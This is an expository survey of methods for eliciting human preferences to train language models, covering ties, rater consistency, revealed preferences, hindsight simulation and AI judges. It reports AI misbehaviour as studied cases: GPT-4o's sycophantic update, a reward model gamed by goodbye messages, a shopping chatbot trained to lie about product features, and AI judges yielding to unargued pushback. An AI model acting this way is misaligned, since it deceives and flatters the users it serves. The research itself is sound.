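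*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties were concentrated among evenly matched models. The median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs of models, but 21.1% for pairs in which neither model won much more often than the other. The analysis averaged hundreds of votes per pair, which can make a weak tendency in individual votes look strong. Ties probably have several causes, so developers would learn more from separate buttons for "equally good", "equally bad" and "cannot judge".

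The Bradley–Terry model has no place for ties, and developers often discard them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, instead adapted two statistical models from around 1970. In one of them, a rater picks a winner only if the difference is large enough to notice. If $d$ is the score of A minus the score of B, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

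The remaining probability goes to a tie, and a larger $\alpha$ makes ties more likely. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $\ln 3$, so that raters call two equally good answers a tie half the time. With a score gap of 2.2, A wins 75% of comparisons, B wins 4% and 21% are ties. Training on a tie pulls the two scores together.

Adding near-ties to ordinary DPO made models worse at translation and summarisation, because DPO had to treat one of two very similar texts as the winner. The adapted versions avoided this decline. *TODO* (2024) reports that another method with a tie option consistently outperformed DPO. But raters did not declare the ties in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The researchers chose the translation pairs, for example, because their automatic quality scores were almost identical.

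Training on ties suits "equally good" better than "cannot judge". If a rater can't follow two answers about reactor chemistry, one may still be far more dangerous than the other, but training on a tie would pull their scores together. The developer should leave that comparison out or ask a chemist to judge it.

### A cheap check on the raters

Unlike an extra button, repeated items don't depend on people noticing that they have no view. They are the main part of the low-cost design that Ghafouri and colleagues propose. Each rater sees 5–8% of their items again, preferably in another session and after at least 20 other items, so they are less likely to remember their first answer. On a job with 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

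In that example, five raters judge 2,000 items each and repeat 100, or 5%. That rate gives too few repeats on shorter tasks. The PluriHarms participants rated 150 prompts each, so they would have repeated only seven or eight. A rater has to judge 300 items at this rate to reach the recommended minimum of 15 repeats.

Using two wordings of a question needs no extra ratings if half the raters see each version. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" Comparing a question about accuracy with one about accuracy and completeness would be unfair, because the second adds a criterion.

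Comparing ratings under two wordings of a question can show the average effect of the wording, but with few raters per item it can't show which items are affected. Suppose independent ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points. The difference between the averages will typically be off by about 1.3 points with 1,000 ratings under each wording, and by about 19 points with five. Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out in the averages, so some raters should see both versions, several days apart.

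The software should also randomise which answer appears on the left, which requires no extra ratings. If raters then choose the left-hand answer 54% of the time over 10,000 comparisons, position is almost certainly influencing them. To find out which raters are affected, the developer can swap the sides in half of the repeats. The table shows how often imaginary raters would choose the same answer again.

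| How the rater chooses | Same sides | Sides swapped | New wording, same sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a settled preference | Nearly always | Nearly always | Nearly always |
| Tosses a coin | Half the time | Half the time | Half the time |
| Always picks the left | Always | Never | Always |
| Follows a cue in the wording | Nearly always | Nearly always | Much less often |
| Always picks the longer answer | Always | Always | Always |

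The checks can't distinguish a rater who always picks the longer answer from one who has read both and has a settled preference. To tell them apart, the developer would need pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better.

### Weighting raters by consistency

A developer who has measured consistency could exclude the least consistent raters or give them less influence. Ghafouri and colleagues propose the second option in the form of a weighted loss:

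$$L = \sum_a \mathrm{Reliability}_a \cdot L_a$$

Here $L_a$ is the loss on rater $a$'s answers. The reliability score combines the rater's results on the consistency checks, for example by taking their average or minimum. It is still unknown whether this improves reward models.

Weighting should help against random guessing. In the earlier coin-tossing example, 40% of raters guess and A wins 74% of comparisons instead of 90%. Suppose the other raters all have firm views. If each rater's weight equals their test–retest consistency, the coin-tossers get a weight of about 0.5 and the others get 1, which raises A's share to 80%. Subtracting the agreement expected by chance would reduce the coin-tossers' weight to zero and restore A's share to 90%.

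Weighting raters by consistency can also do harm if some of them follow a simple rule. Suppose 40% always choose B because it is longer. The rest read both answers carefully, and each has a 90% chance of choosing A each time, so A wins 54% of comparisons. The careful raters repeat their choices 82% of the time, while the raters who go by length always do. Weighting by consistency therefore lowers A's share to 49.6%, and the reward model ranks B first.

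Paying raters for consistency would carry a similar risk, because they could easily earn the bonus by following a simple rule, such as judging answers by length. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that developers should improve how they monitor and reward raters instead of correcting noisy labels afterwards. It adds that the main obstacle is the lack of correct answers in preference data to check raters against.

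### Building a preference with care

The remedies so far try to separate real preferences from other answers. Some decision researchers instead start from the view that people often have to build their preferences, and study how people can do this well. Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic set out this approach in *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993). Economists often ask people how much they would pay to protect something like a wetland, although few people have ever put a price on one. Gregory and colleagues argued that such questions require people to do too much at once. They wanted researchers to work like architects, helping to build a defensible value, rather than like archaeologists uncovering one that already exists.

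Their procedure splits the decision into attributes, such as wildlife, recreation and jobs. People judge each option on each attribute, decide how much the attributes matter, and combine the results:

$$V = \sum_k w_k v_k$$

Here $v_k$ is the option's score on attribute $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that attribute. Suppose two people both give a chatbot's answer A 90 for accuracy and 40 for warmth, and answer B 70 for accuracy and 90 for warmth. The first weights the two attributes equally, and so values A at 65 and B at 80. The second gives accuracy 80% of the weight, and so values A at 80 and B at 74. They disagree only about how much each attribute matters, which a simple choice between A and B would not have revealed.

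Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, proposed a "building code" of guidelines to prevent common faults in how people construct preferences. They argued that the right code depends on the purpose. Someone predicting what people will choose should reproduce the conditions of the real choice, including hurry and distraction, while someone designing a policy should help people avoid those influences. A developer might therefore use quick reactions to predict which of two answers users will click on, but should use a slower procedure to decide what the model should refuse.

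Ghafouri and colleagues similarly recommend asking whether an answer is accurate, complete and clearly written instead of whether it is "high quality". Three questions take longer to answer than one, and they leave out any quality the developer didn't think to list. The weights people give to each quality can also be unstable, as they were in the experiments with bets. Asking people for their weights directly is another form of question, which may itself affect the answer.

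*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested a less demanding change, in which raters still chose between whole answers but had more help. When raters also saw guidelines and a language model's notes on the task and the qualities to look for, their labels raised the reward model's score by 1.1 points. With the full procedure, which added search engines and advanced AI models, the gain was 3.2 points. The first gain is small, since the three sets of comparisons used in the experiment already differed by up to 0.6 points. The score doesn't show whether the second gain came from raters checking facts better or from raters adopting the AI models' opinions.

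### Reasons and interviews

Wu suggests making raters state their criteria before they choose, but did not test this. Older experiments give some cause for doubt. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. The ratings correlated with experts' rankings at 0.55 among students who simply tasted the jams, but at 0.11 among those who first analysed why they liked or disliked each one. Wilson and Schooler thought that people focus on reasons that are easy to put into words, even if these have little to do with how much they like the jam.

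Wilson and colleagues later let students choose a poster to take home. Those who had first analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters weeks afterwards. Asking for reasons first may therefore make it harder to learn a user's taste in tone. There is a better case for asking in safety decisions, because the developer has to justify the rule to others and needs reasons that people can examine.

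A language model can also interview people about what they want. Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues called this generative active task elicitation in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). The interviewer spends about five minutes asking open questions or presenting borderline cases it has invented, and a language model then uses the transcript to predict the person's decisions in new cases. In one task, the interviewer asked people when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. The interviews were often more informative than instructions people wrote themselves or examples they labelled, and people found them less effort.

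Participants also reported that the questions raised considerations they had not thought of. This is useful if the person would have wanted to take them into account. But in Zaller and Feldman's theory, bringing a new consideration to mind can change the answer, so the interviewer may be influencing the preference it is meant to measure. If people judge the test cases after the interview, accurate predictions can't rule this out, because the interview may have influenced those judgments too.

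Research on improving the questions often avoids this problem by assuming that people's preferences are fixed. *STaR-GATE* (2024) trained a model to ask better questions, and its final answers beat those of the original model on 72% of tasks, but the users were simulated characters with fixed profiles. In *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026), Fukuda and Inoue choose each question based on how much information they expect it to provide, allowing for the chance that people won't answer. They assume that preferences don't change over time, and test the method only in simulation. Tests on simulated people with fixed preferences can show whether a method finds those preferences efficiently, but not whether its questions would change a real person's preferences.

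### What people think after discussion

Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, gives people much more time and information. A random sample of the public answers a questionnaire and then receives balanced briefing materials. Participants discuss the issues in small groups with trained moderators, and they put questions to experts who disagree with one another. At the end, they answer the questionnaire again.

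Opinions can change a great deal. In a series of polls for Texas electricity companies in the late 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. In 2019, *America in One Room* brought 523 registered voters together for a long weekend. Among the Republicans who took part, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States legally fell from 79% to 40%.

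These figures don't show that the first answers were non-attitudes, since people with firm views may have changed their minds. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), by Cynthia Farrar, James Fishkin and colleagues, describes an experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, that gives a better idea of whose views change. Participants discussed the expansion of the local airport, a well-known controversy, and the sharing of tax revenue between towns, which few people had thought about. Half discussed the airport first and half revenue sharing, so the researchers could compare people who had discussed an issue with people who had not. Discussion had a much larger effect on opinions about revenue sharing. Deliberation therefore seems to influence people most on issues where they are least likely to have a view beforehand.

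Gathering hundreds of participants for a weekend is far too expensive for rating individual chatbot answers, but it is more realistic for setting a few general rules.

### Clarified or installed?

People who have deliberated, completed an interview or learned a scoring rule may give very stable answers afterwards. They may have worked out what they wanted, or they may have absorbed a view from the procedure. Asking them again later can't show which happened, because we would expect the same answer either way. In the driving game, people trained to count points applied the rule fairly consistently even though they only partly agreed with it.

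A developer could learn more by randomly assigning people to different procedures that all seem fair. Suppose two AI interviewers discuss the same safety rule with 500 people each. Afterwards, 70% of the first group and 40% of the second support the rule. If the groups were alike at the start, at least 30% of people would have reached a different conclusion with the other interviewer, however firmly they now hold their view. If both groups ended at 70%, the choice of interviewer would be less likely to explain people's views, although the interviewers might share a bias. Varying the briefing materials and the order of the arguments would test for other influences.

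Asking people about concrete cases beforehand would also help. Someone who objected to several chatbot answers for being condescending, and later supports a rule that users should get frank information, was probably already concerned about this. If earlier judgments don't predict people's final views but the choice of interviewer does, the procedure probably produced those views.

Another way to test a stated preference is to ask people how they feel about their choice later, as with the students who took posters home. A user could try the style they chose in an interview alongside the one they rejected, without knowing which is which. This works less well for safety rules, because most users never see the harm that a refusal prevents.

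Asking people whether they stand by their new view gives weaker evidence, because people in the choice blindness experiments readily defended choices they had never made.

Gregory and colleagues' approach suggests that people can form a new preference without having it imposed on them, as a jury forms a verdict. A view based on good information and a fair hearing of both sides may be the best available, unless an arbitrary detail, such as who spoke first, decided it.

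## Can behaviour, later outcomes or AI judges replace stated preferences?

Even a carefully designed question relies on people to state their preferences. Developers can instead observe what users do, find out how a response worked out for them, or have an AI system compare responses.

### What users do with an answer

Economists call a preference inferred from someone's actions a revealed preference. For chatbot users, those actions include clicking on one suggestion and ignoring another, deleting a paragraph of a drafted email, pressing a thumbs-up button or coming back the next day. Unlike hired raters, users are judging answers to their own questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for training on such signals because raters who follow a company's guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities.

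Meta's chatbot lets users mark an answer with a heart. Researchers at the company trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would receive one, then added its score to the usual scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, giving this new score a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%.

Safety scores fell at both weights, and helpfulness scores fell more at the higher weight. The answers became more cheerful, and too much training on hearts led the model to end answers with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave a heart when ending a friendly conversation, so saying goodbye was an easy way to earn one. Users rarely gave hearts to refusals, so the reward model sometimes scored a correct refusal too low. Filtering the training data barely helped, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate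 safety score to compensate.

Only about one answer in a thousand received a heart, and the training data labelled all the others as negative. A user who got what they needed and closed the app therefore counted the same as one who gave up in annoyance.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week or two later. An increase of ten percentage points in a new user's rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. But if the rate in the live test started at about 0.1%, a 28% increase would have raised it by only 0.03 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, that would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%, so the extra hearts are very weak evidence that users were more satisfied in the long run.

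A user's next message can be more informative than a missing heart because it can show which part of an answer was wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence and complains. The method calculates how likely the model was to write each word of its answer, first without the complaint and then with it. Training discourages the words that the complaint makes less likely, which here should be everything after "yes". But a follow-up such as "make it longer" may be a complaint about the first answer or a new wish that the answer prompted. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes such feedback in its subtitle as "noisy as a learning signal".

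Developers also treat continued use as a signal. Meta optimised the model in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) for social engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours. They combined its scores with data from past experiments to forecast whether a new version of an assistant would raise or lower engagement. In 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, they never forecast a rise when engagement clearly fell, or a fall when it clearly rose. Engagement is evidently predictable, but a user may return within six hours because the first answer helped or because it was wrong.

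### When longer sessions are worse

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses the example of a party guest to explain why people can spend hours on a website and regret it. If the guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, the host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. Refilling the bowl would be safer if it held salad.

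In their model, a user with an impulsive side and a considered side looks at a series of items, such as videos. After each item, there is a probability $p$ that the impulsive side moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the considered side decides whether to stay. It still wants more with probability $q$ after each item, and once it has had enough, it gets nothing from the rest. If a wanted item is worth $v$ on average, and each item takes time that would be worth $W$ elsewhere, the average net value of a visit is

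$$\frac{v-W}{1-q} \;-\; \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term comes from the items the user wanted and the second from those they watched after they had had enough. The table gives the results for $v = 1.5$ and $W = 1$.

| Version of the site | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| More worthwhile | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Harder to leave | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
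| Harder still to leave | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

The second and third versions would score the same on a test that measured only session length, although one is better for users than the original and the other is worse. With the last version, the user's considered side expects to lose by visiting, so the user stays away. Engagement can therefore rise steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to heavy users suddenly deleting their accounts.

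The platform in this model has only one goal, which is to make its users happy. It makes the mistake of treating time spent as a sign of satisfaction, so removing the profit motive would not solve the problem. The model describes feeds of posts and videos, but chatbots may well have the same problem. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet is probably glad of the help, but someone who talks to a companion chatbot until 3 a.m. may be glad of the conversation or may regret staying up.

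Kleinberg and colleagues suggest supplementing behavioural data with small amounts of other data. A developer could ask some users the next day whether they were glad they had stayed, but this would bring back the problems with stated preferences.

### The same behaviour from opposite wishes

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered side's wishes as the user's actual preferences. This is a plausible choice, but behaviour alone could not have told them to make it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this point. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which records what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour $\pi$:

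$$p(R) = \pi$$

The planner $p$ includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour $\pi$ and must work out both $p$ and the person's wants $R$. For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would produce that behaviour from those wants. A user who talks to a chatbot until 3 a.m. may want the conversation more than sleep and be acting sensibly, or may want sleep but be unable to stop. They may even want the opposite of everything they do and always choose the worst option available.

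Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer can already predict everything the person will do. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either, and may not even rule out the last one, which sounds absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By this measure, one of the simplest explanations is that people are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do. And if we reverse both the wants and the planner in a realistic explanation, the result is about as simple and predicts the same behaviour.

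A realistic account of people's choices has to be complicated because human errors are complicated. For the students who bid more for a keyboard after considering a higher arbitrary price, it would have to specify how much that price affected each bid. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of their case but don't prove it, and they call it a conjecture.

They conclude that anyone who infers preferences from behaviour needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People routinely make such assumptions about one another. If someone asks a chatbot to remind them to go to bed at eleven and is still talking to it at three, most of us would assume the reminder reflects what they want. The Bradley–Terry model also includes a normative assumption, because it treats every departure from the higher-scoring option as random.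 If users click on the first suggestion out of habit, a developer who uses the model without accounting for position will conclude that users like whatever comes first.

Asking people which of their actions were mistakes is only a partial solution. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgments of their own values and rationality can change with the order of the questions.

Observed behaviour can reflect constructed preferences too. The casino patrons who reversed their preferences between bets were making real choices. How an app presents the options can also affect what people do.

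### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

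The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and training can greatly amplify even a slight bias like this.

Before the launch, the model did well in OpenAI's own evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, a comparison of two versions on randomly chosen users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for flattery. The company chose to trust the users' response and later called this "the wrong call". It promised to let doubts like the testers' block future launches, even when A/B tests look good.

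Users may well have liked the answers when they rated them. In a shorter account a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

The episode is good evidence that approval in the moment can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence about what caused the flattery. OpenAI described its assessment as early, published no measurements and did not isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can make flattery worse in some cases. A thumbs-up is also closer to a stated preference than to behaviour such as returning the next day, because the user presses it to express an opinion.

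Long-term satisfaction is harder to use for training. If someone is still using a chatbot after a month, the developer can't easily tell which of several hundred answers led them to stay. Han and colleagues found hearts easy to predict, but warn that very long-term signals such as continued use can be much harder to predict.

### Judging after the consequences

Developers could instead simulate the consequences of an answer and show them to the evaluator. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Their main example is a chatbot in an online shop. It knows the features of three products, and customers have to ask about them. To collect training data, the researchers go through the following steps:

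1. A simulated customer who needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, questions the chatbot.
2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves without buying.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, for example that the television turns out to have only 4K resolution.
4. An evaluator compares this experience with one from another shop, knowing how both turned out, and picks the better service.
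5. The researchers train the chatbot on these choices by reinforcement learning or DPO.

Without the third step, the evaluator has to predict whether the television will suit the customer, and the chatbot's claims influence that prediction. Training can then reward the chatbot for falsely claiming that the television has 8K resolution. The simulated outcome does not depend on the chatbot's claims, so lying no longer increases the reward. This holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, as long as its errors are unrelated to those claims.

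Liang and colleagues scored customers' results from −1 to 1: −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. In one simulated test, a chatbot trained on immediate judgments achieved a satisfaction score of 0.97 on the same scale, but customers' actual results averaged −0.71. Training with hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised actual results to 0.18. When a much smaller model simulated the outcomes, actual results were still 0.12.

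The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, half with each. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained with hindsight |
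|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' initial ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. The first chatbot's initial ratings also had no significant correlation with how well the customer had done.

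The training had some effect beyond shopping. On TrustLLM, a set of tests of trustworthiness, average accuracy on tasks that tempt a model to make things up was 0.44 before either kind of training, 0.43 after training on immediate judgments and 0.50 after training with hindsight. The share of requests for private information that the model refused went from 0.62 to 0.58 with immediate judgments and 0.71 with hindsight. Sycophancy, measured as the rate at which answers shifted with the user's stated preferences, changed little, from 0.685 to 0.700 with immediate judgments and 0.667 with hindsight. The models were small and are now old, and the tests don't show how much a current one would gain.

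A language model also played the customers and the evaluator during training. To check it against people, Liang and colleagues had 30 participants judge each of ten scenarios, and the model's judgments matched the majority's in all ten. That is encouraging, but this result would not be surprising even if the true rate of agreement were only about 75%.

The method can also reward a chatbot for leaving out information. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. The chatbot recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one, although another suitable model cost $770. An evaluator who learns only that the dishwasher has adjustable racks will be satisfied. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that revealed the features of all the products, but a developer will seldom know how every alternative would have turned out.

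### Better informed or less constructed?

People are clearly better informed when they judge in hindsight. The shopping study can't show whether their judgments are also less constructed, because the researchers told participants what to want. Participants didn't have to decide whether 8K resolution mattered to them, so their second rating mainly corrected a mistaken belief about the product.

Learning that a television has 4K resolution doesn't tell a customer how satisfied to be if they have no idea whether they would notice the difference between 4K and 8K. Watching films on it for a month might. That could reveal a stable preference, as Plott and Simonson would expect, but a description of a simulated outcome is only more text. One version might emphasise the $500 the customer saved and another the sharper picture they missed. If the rating changed with the description, hindsight would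 have removed one source of error, but the preference would be as constructed as before.

Luck also affects judgments in hindsight. Suppose a chatbot recommends the better of two treatments, which works 90% of the time, while the other works 80%. If an evaluator sees one simulated patient for each treatment, the better one will look worse in 8% of comparisons and better in 18%. These errors cancel out over enough simulations, as do those of raters who choose at random.

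Deciding which consequences to simulate is harder. For the question about objects used in self-harm, raters would probably reach a different verdict if they saw a nursing student pass an exam than if they saw a teenager get hurt, because the simulation would determine which consideration came to mind. Showing each outcome as often as it occurs would be fairer than leaving raters to imagine the consequences, but the developer would need to know who asks the question and why. Even then, people may have no settled view on how many students' convenience outweighs the risk to one teenager.

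### Letting a language model judge

AI feedback replaces the human rater with an AI judge. The judge receives a prompt, two outputs and instructions on what to look for, then chooses between the outputs. The developer can then train a reward model on these choices in the usual way. Some developers also give the judge a written set of principles. Liang and colleagues cite research in which this approach performed about as well as human feedback.

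Developers can repeat questions, reword them and swap the order of the outputs much more easily with an AI judge than with a human rater. An AI judge doesn't get bored, and developers can hide its earlier answers from it, which is impossible with a person. Its answers may still be no more stable than a person's.

Wu adapted the choice blindness experiment for 15 language models. Each model compared 200 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF and explained its choices. In the next message, Wu calmly thanked the model for preferring the response it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases.

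Most of the models therefore did much better than the human raters, who had let 91% of the swaps pass. But the models had an easier test, because they could reread their first answer while people had to rely on memory. When Wu first asked for only a choice, without an explanation, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, went from accepting it 1.5% of the time to 51.7%. Six models almost always objected in both versions.

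In another condition, the message correctly stated which response the model had chosen but added that the other one was much better and that the model should reconsider. Models then changed their answer at a median rate of 91.4%. The median covers 13 of the 15 models because a coding error mixed a false statement into this condition for the other two.

A model that reliably remembers its choice may therefore still abandon it as soon as someone disagrees. The message gave no argument, so the models had learned nothing new about the responses. Nobody argues with the judge in routine AI feedback, so the 91.4% figure is less worrying for ordinary training data. It matters more when a user discusses a verdict with the judge, or when one of the responses contains text meant to influence the verdict. Many of the models Wu tested were small or are now old, so current judges may be less easily swayed.

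Wu also reports that models accepted false statements more often when their original preference disagreed with the human label in the dataset. Wu classed these preferences as weak, but some of them may have been strong.

### Two questions, two valuations

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (August 2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested whether language models give compatible answers to different questions about the same preferences. They gave six models short descriptions of what a person wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel. One type of question asked for the most the person would pay for an item. The other asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another.

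Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $300 for flight A and $400 for flight B. If A costs $250 and B costs $330, A is worth $50 more than its price and B is worth $70 more. When the model compares the flights directly, it should therefore estimate that B could cost $20 more and still be as good a choice as A. If it instead estimates that B would have to be $30 cheaper to match A, the direct comparison favours A even though the separate valuations favour B.

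Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 such questions, 15 times each, and compared the average answers to cancel out most of the random variation. They then looked for the set of valuations that best fitted each model's answers, separately for nine combinations of a description and a type of purchase. For five models, no set of valuations could account for the answers in any of the nine combinations. For Qwen 3.6 27B, this was true in four of the nine combinations. Its answers were not necessarily more consistent, since it had the largest errors of any model on hotels. They may have varied too much between attempts for the test to be conclusive.

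The remaining errors averaged 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19% to 45% for hotels, though the hotel questions had a different design. The two types of question gave significantly different valuations in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. The valuations clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 12.5% of comparisons.

The models' answers depended on the form of the question, like those of the gamblers who chose one bet but put a higher price on another. But Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so we can't tell whether the models were less consistent than the people they stood in for. They also tested valuations in dollars, and a judge that only has to choose between two chatbot answers may do better.

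### What an AI judge can stand in for

Developers train most language models partly on people's preferences, so an AI judge may share those people's bias towards long or agreeable answers. Comparing its ratings with human ratings would not reveal a shared bias. A judge that matched human raters perfectly would also reproduce the effects of wording and answer order on their ratings.

Relying on one judge also lets the same mistake affect a whole dataset. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of AI judgments. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, and nobody noticed the bug until people inspected the data by hand months after its release.

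How much these problems matter depends on which of Coyne's roles the AI judge takes over. It can apply a company's policy or supply evidence, for instance by checking whether a medical answer is accurate. But it can only predict what a representative group of the public would decide, and that prediction has none of the authority of the group's actual decision.

For personalisation, an AI judge needs information about the individual user. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that models made a larger share of substantive improvements, as opposed to stylistic edits, when they revised an answer using a user's feedback than when they revised it without the feedback. For example, a judge can often detect that an email is too long, but unless the user mentions it, the judge can't detect that the recipient is the user's former boss and that the second paragraph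 will offend her.

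## Should training aim at values, norms or written principles instead?

People usually have a reason for preferring one chatbot answer to another, for example that it was more honest or less patronising. Some researchers want developers to train models on these reasons, or on shared standards of behaviour, and to treat preferences only as evidence of those reasons or standards.

### The standards of a good assistant

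Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences would be the wrong target even if people reported them accurately. They begin by pointing out that a preference gives a reward model only a ranking of two options. Without the reasons behind the ranking, a system can easily misjudge what people would want in a new case. Suppose two patients both prefer the shorter explanation of a blood test. One wants the facts without padding, while the other is frightened and would rather not know the details. Their choices produce identical data, but the patients would probably want different answers if the next test showed something serious.

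On this account, people construct the ranking from their values. They judge the options by concepts such as honesty and kindness, then weigh these judgments against one another. The weights depend on the context, and sometimes people can't find any, but a reward model still has to give each option a number. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy where they risk severe poverty and moving to a prosperous country without political freedom. They may think neither option is better, but they don't regard the two as exactly equal, since a slightly higher salary abroad would not settle the matter.

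People's preferences also change. When they change because someone has learned more, a system could aim at what that person would want if fully informed. But people can also adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and then neither their earlier nor their later preferences are obviously the ones to serve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers need another standard to decide between them, and propose the norms of the system's role.

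For a general assistant, these norms might include admitting uncertainty about what the user wants, helping with a hard choice without pretending to know which option is best, and refusing to help harm others. The assistant would still learn each user's preferences, but the norms would govern how it used them. For example, if a furious user asked for an email humiliating a colleague, a good assistant might try to talk them out of sending it, whichever draft they said they preferred.

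The norms should come from agreement among the people the system affects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this approach contractualist, after the philosophical tradition that bases moral rules on what people with different interests could accept. Its stricter versions would require a developer to justify each norm on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on a set of norms far more easily than on a way to compare everyone's preferences.

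The proposal would change practice less than it seems to. Raters who judge whether an answer is harmless are usually assessing how well it meets a standard, not reporting what they would enjoy reading. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF is already a way to learn such standards from examples. They also accept reward models for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people can usually weigh time against comfort.

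Aiming at values, norms or written principles instead of preferences mainly changes how a developer interprets the data. Suppose most raters overlook demeaning stereotypes. A model that produces such stereotypes can match the raters' preferences and still be harmful. A developer aiming for harmlessness would treat that as a failure and could correct it by giving more weight to the people the stereotypes affect.

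Few researchers distinguish values from preferences, according to Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. Their sampling made this result more likely, because they chose papers that cite four well-known works, at least three of which are about RLHF.

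### From interviews to a moral graph

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) introduces moral graph elicitation, a way to ask people about their values directly. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, the paper defines values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely a means to an end. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something they care about for its own sake.

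The method has five steps:

1. The participant picks one of three contentious questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do.
2. An interviewer, which is a chatbot running on GPT-4, asks what a good answer should take into account. If the participant replies with a slogan or a rule, it asks what good thing the rule protects, or about a time when the participant acted on it.
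3. The interviewer summarises the value on a card, as a short list of things that someone with this value pays attention to. The participant can edit the card.
4. GPT-4 writes stories in which a person moves from one participant's value to another's. Participants say whether the person in the story became wiser.
5. Where most of them agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second and label it with the situation it applies to. The cards and arrows make up the moral graph.

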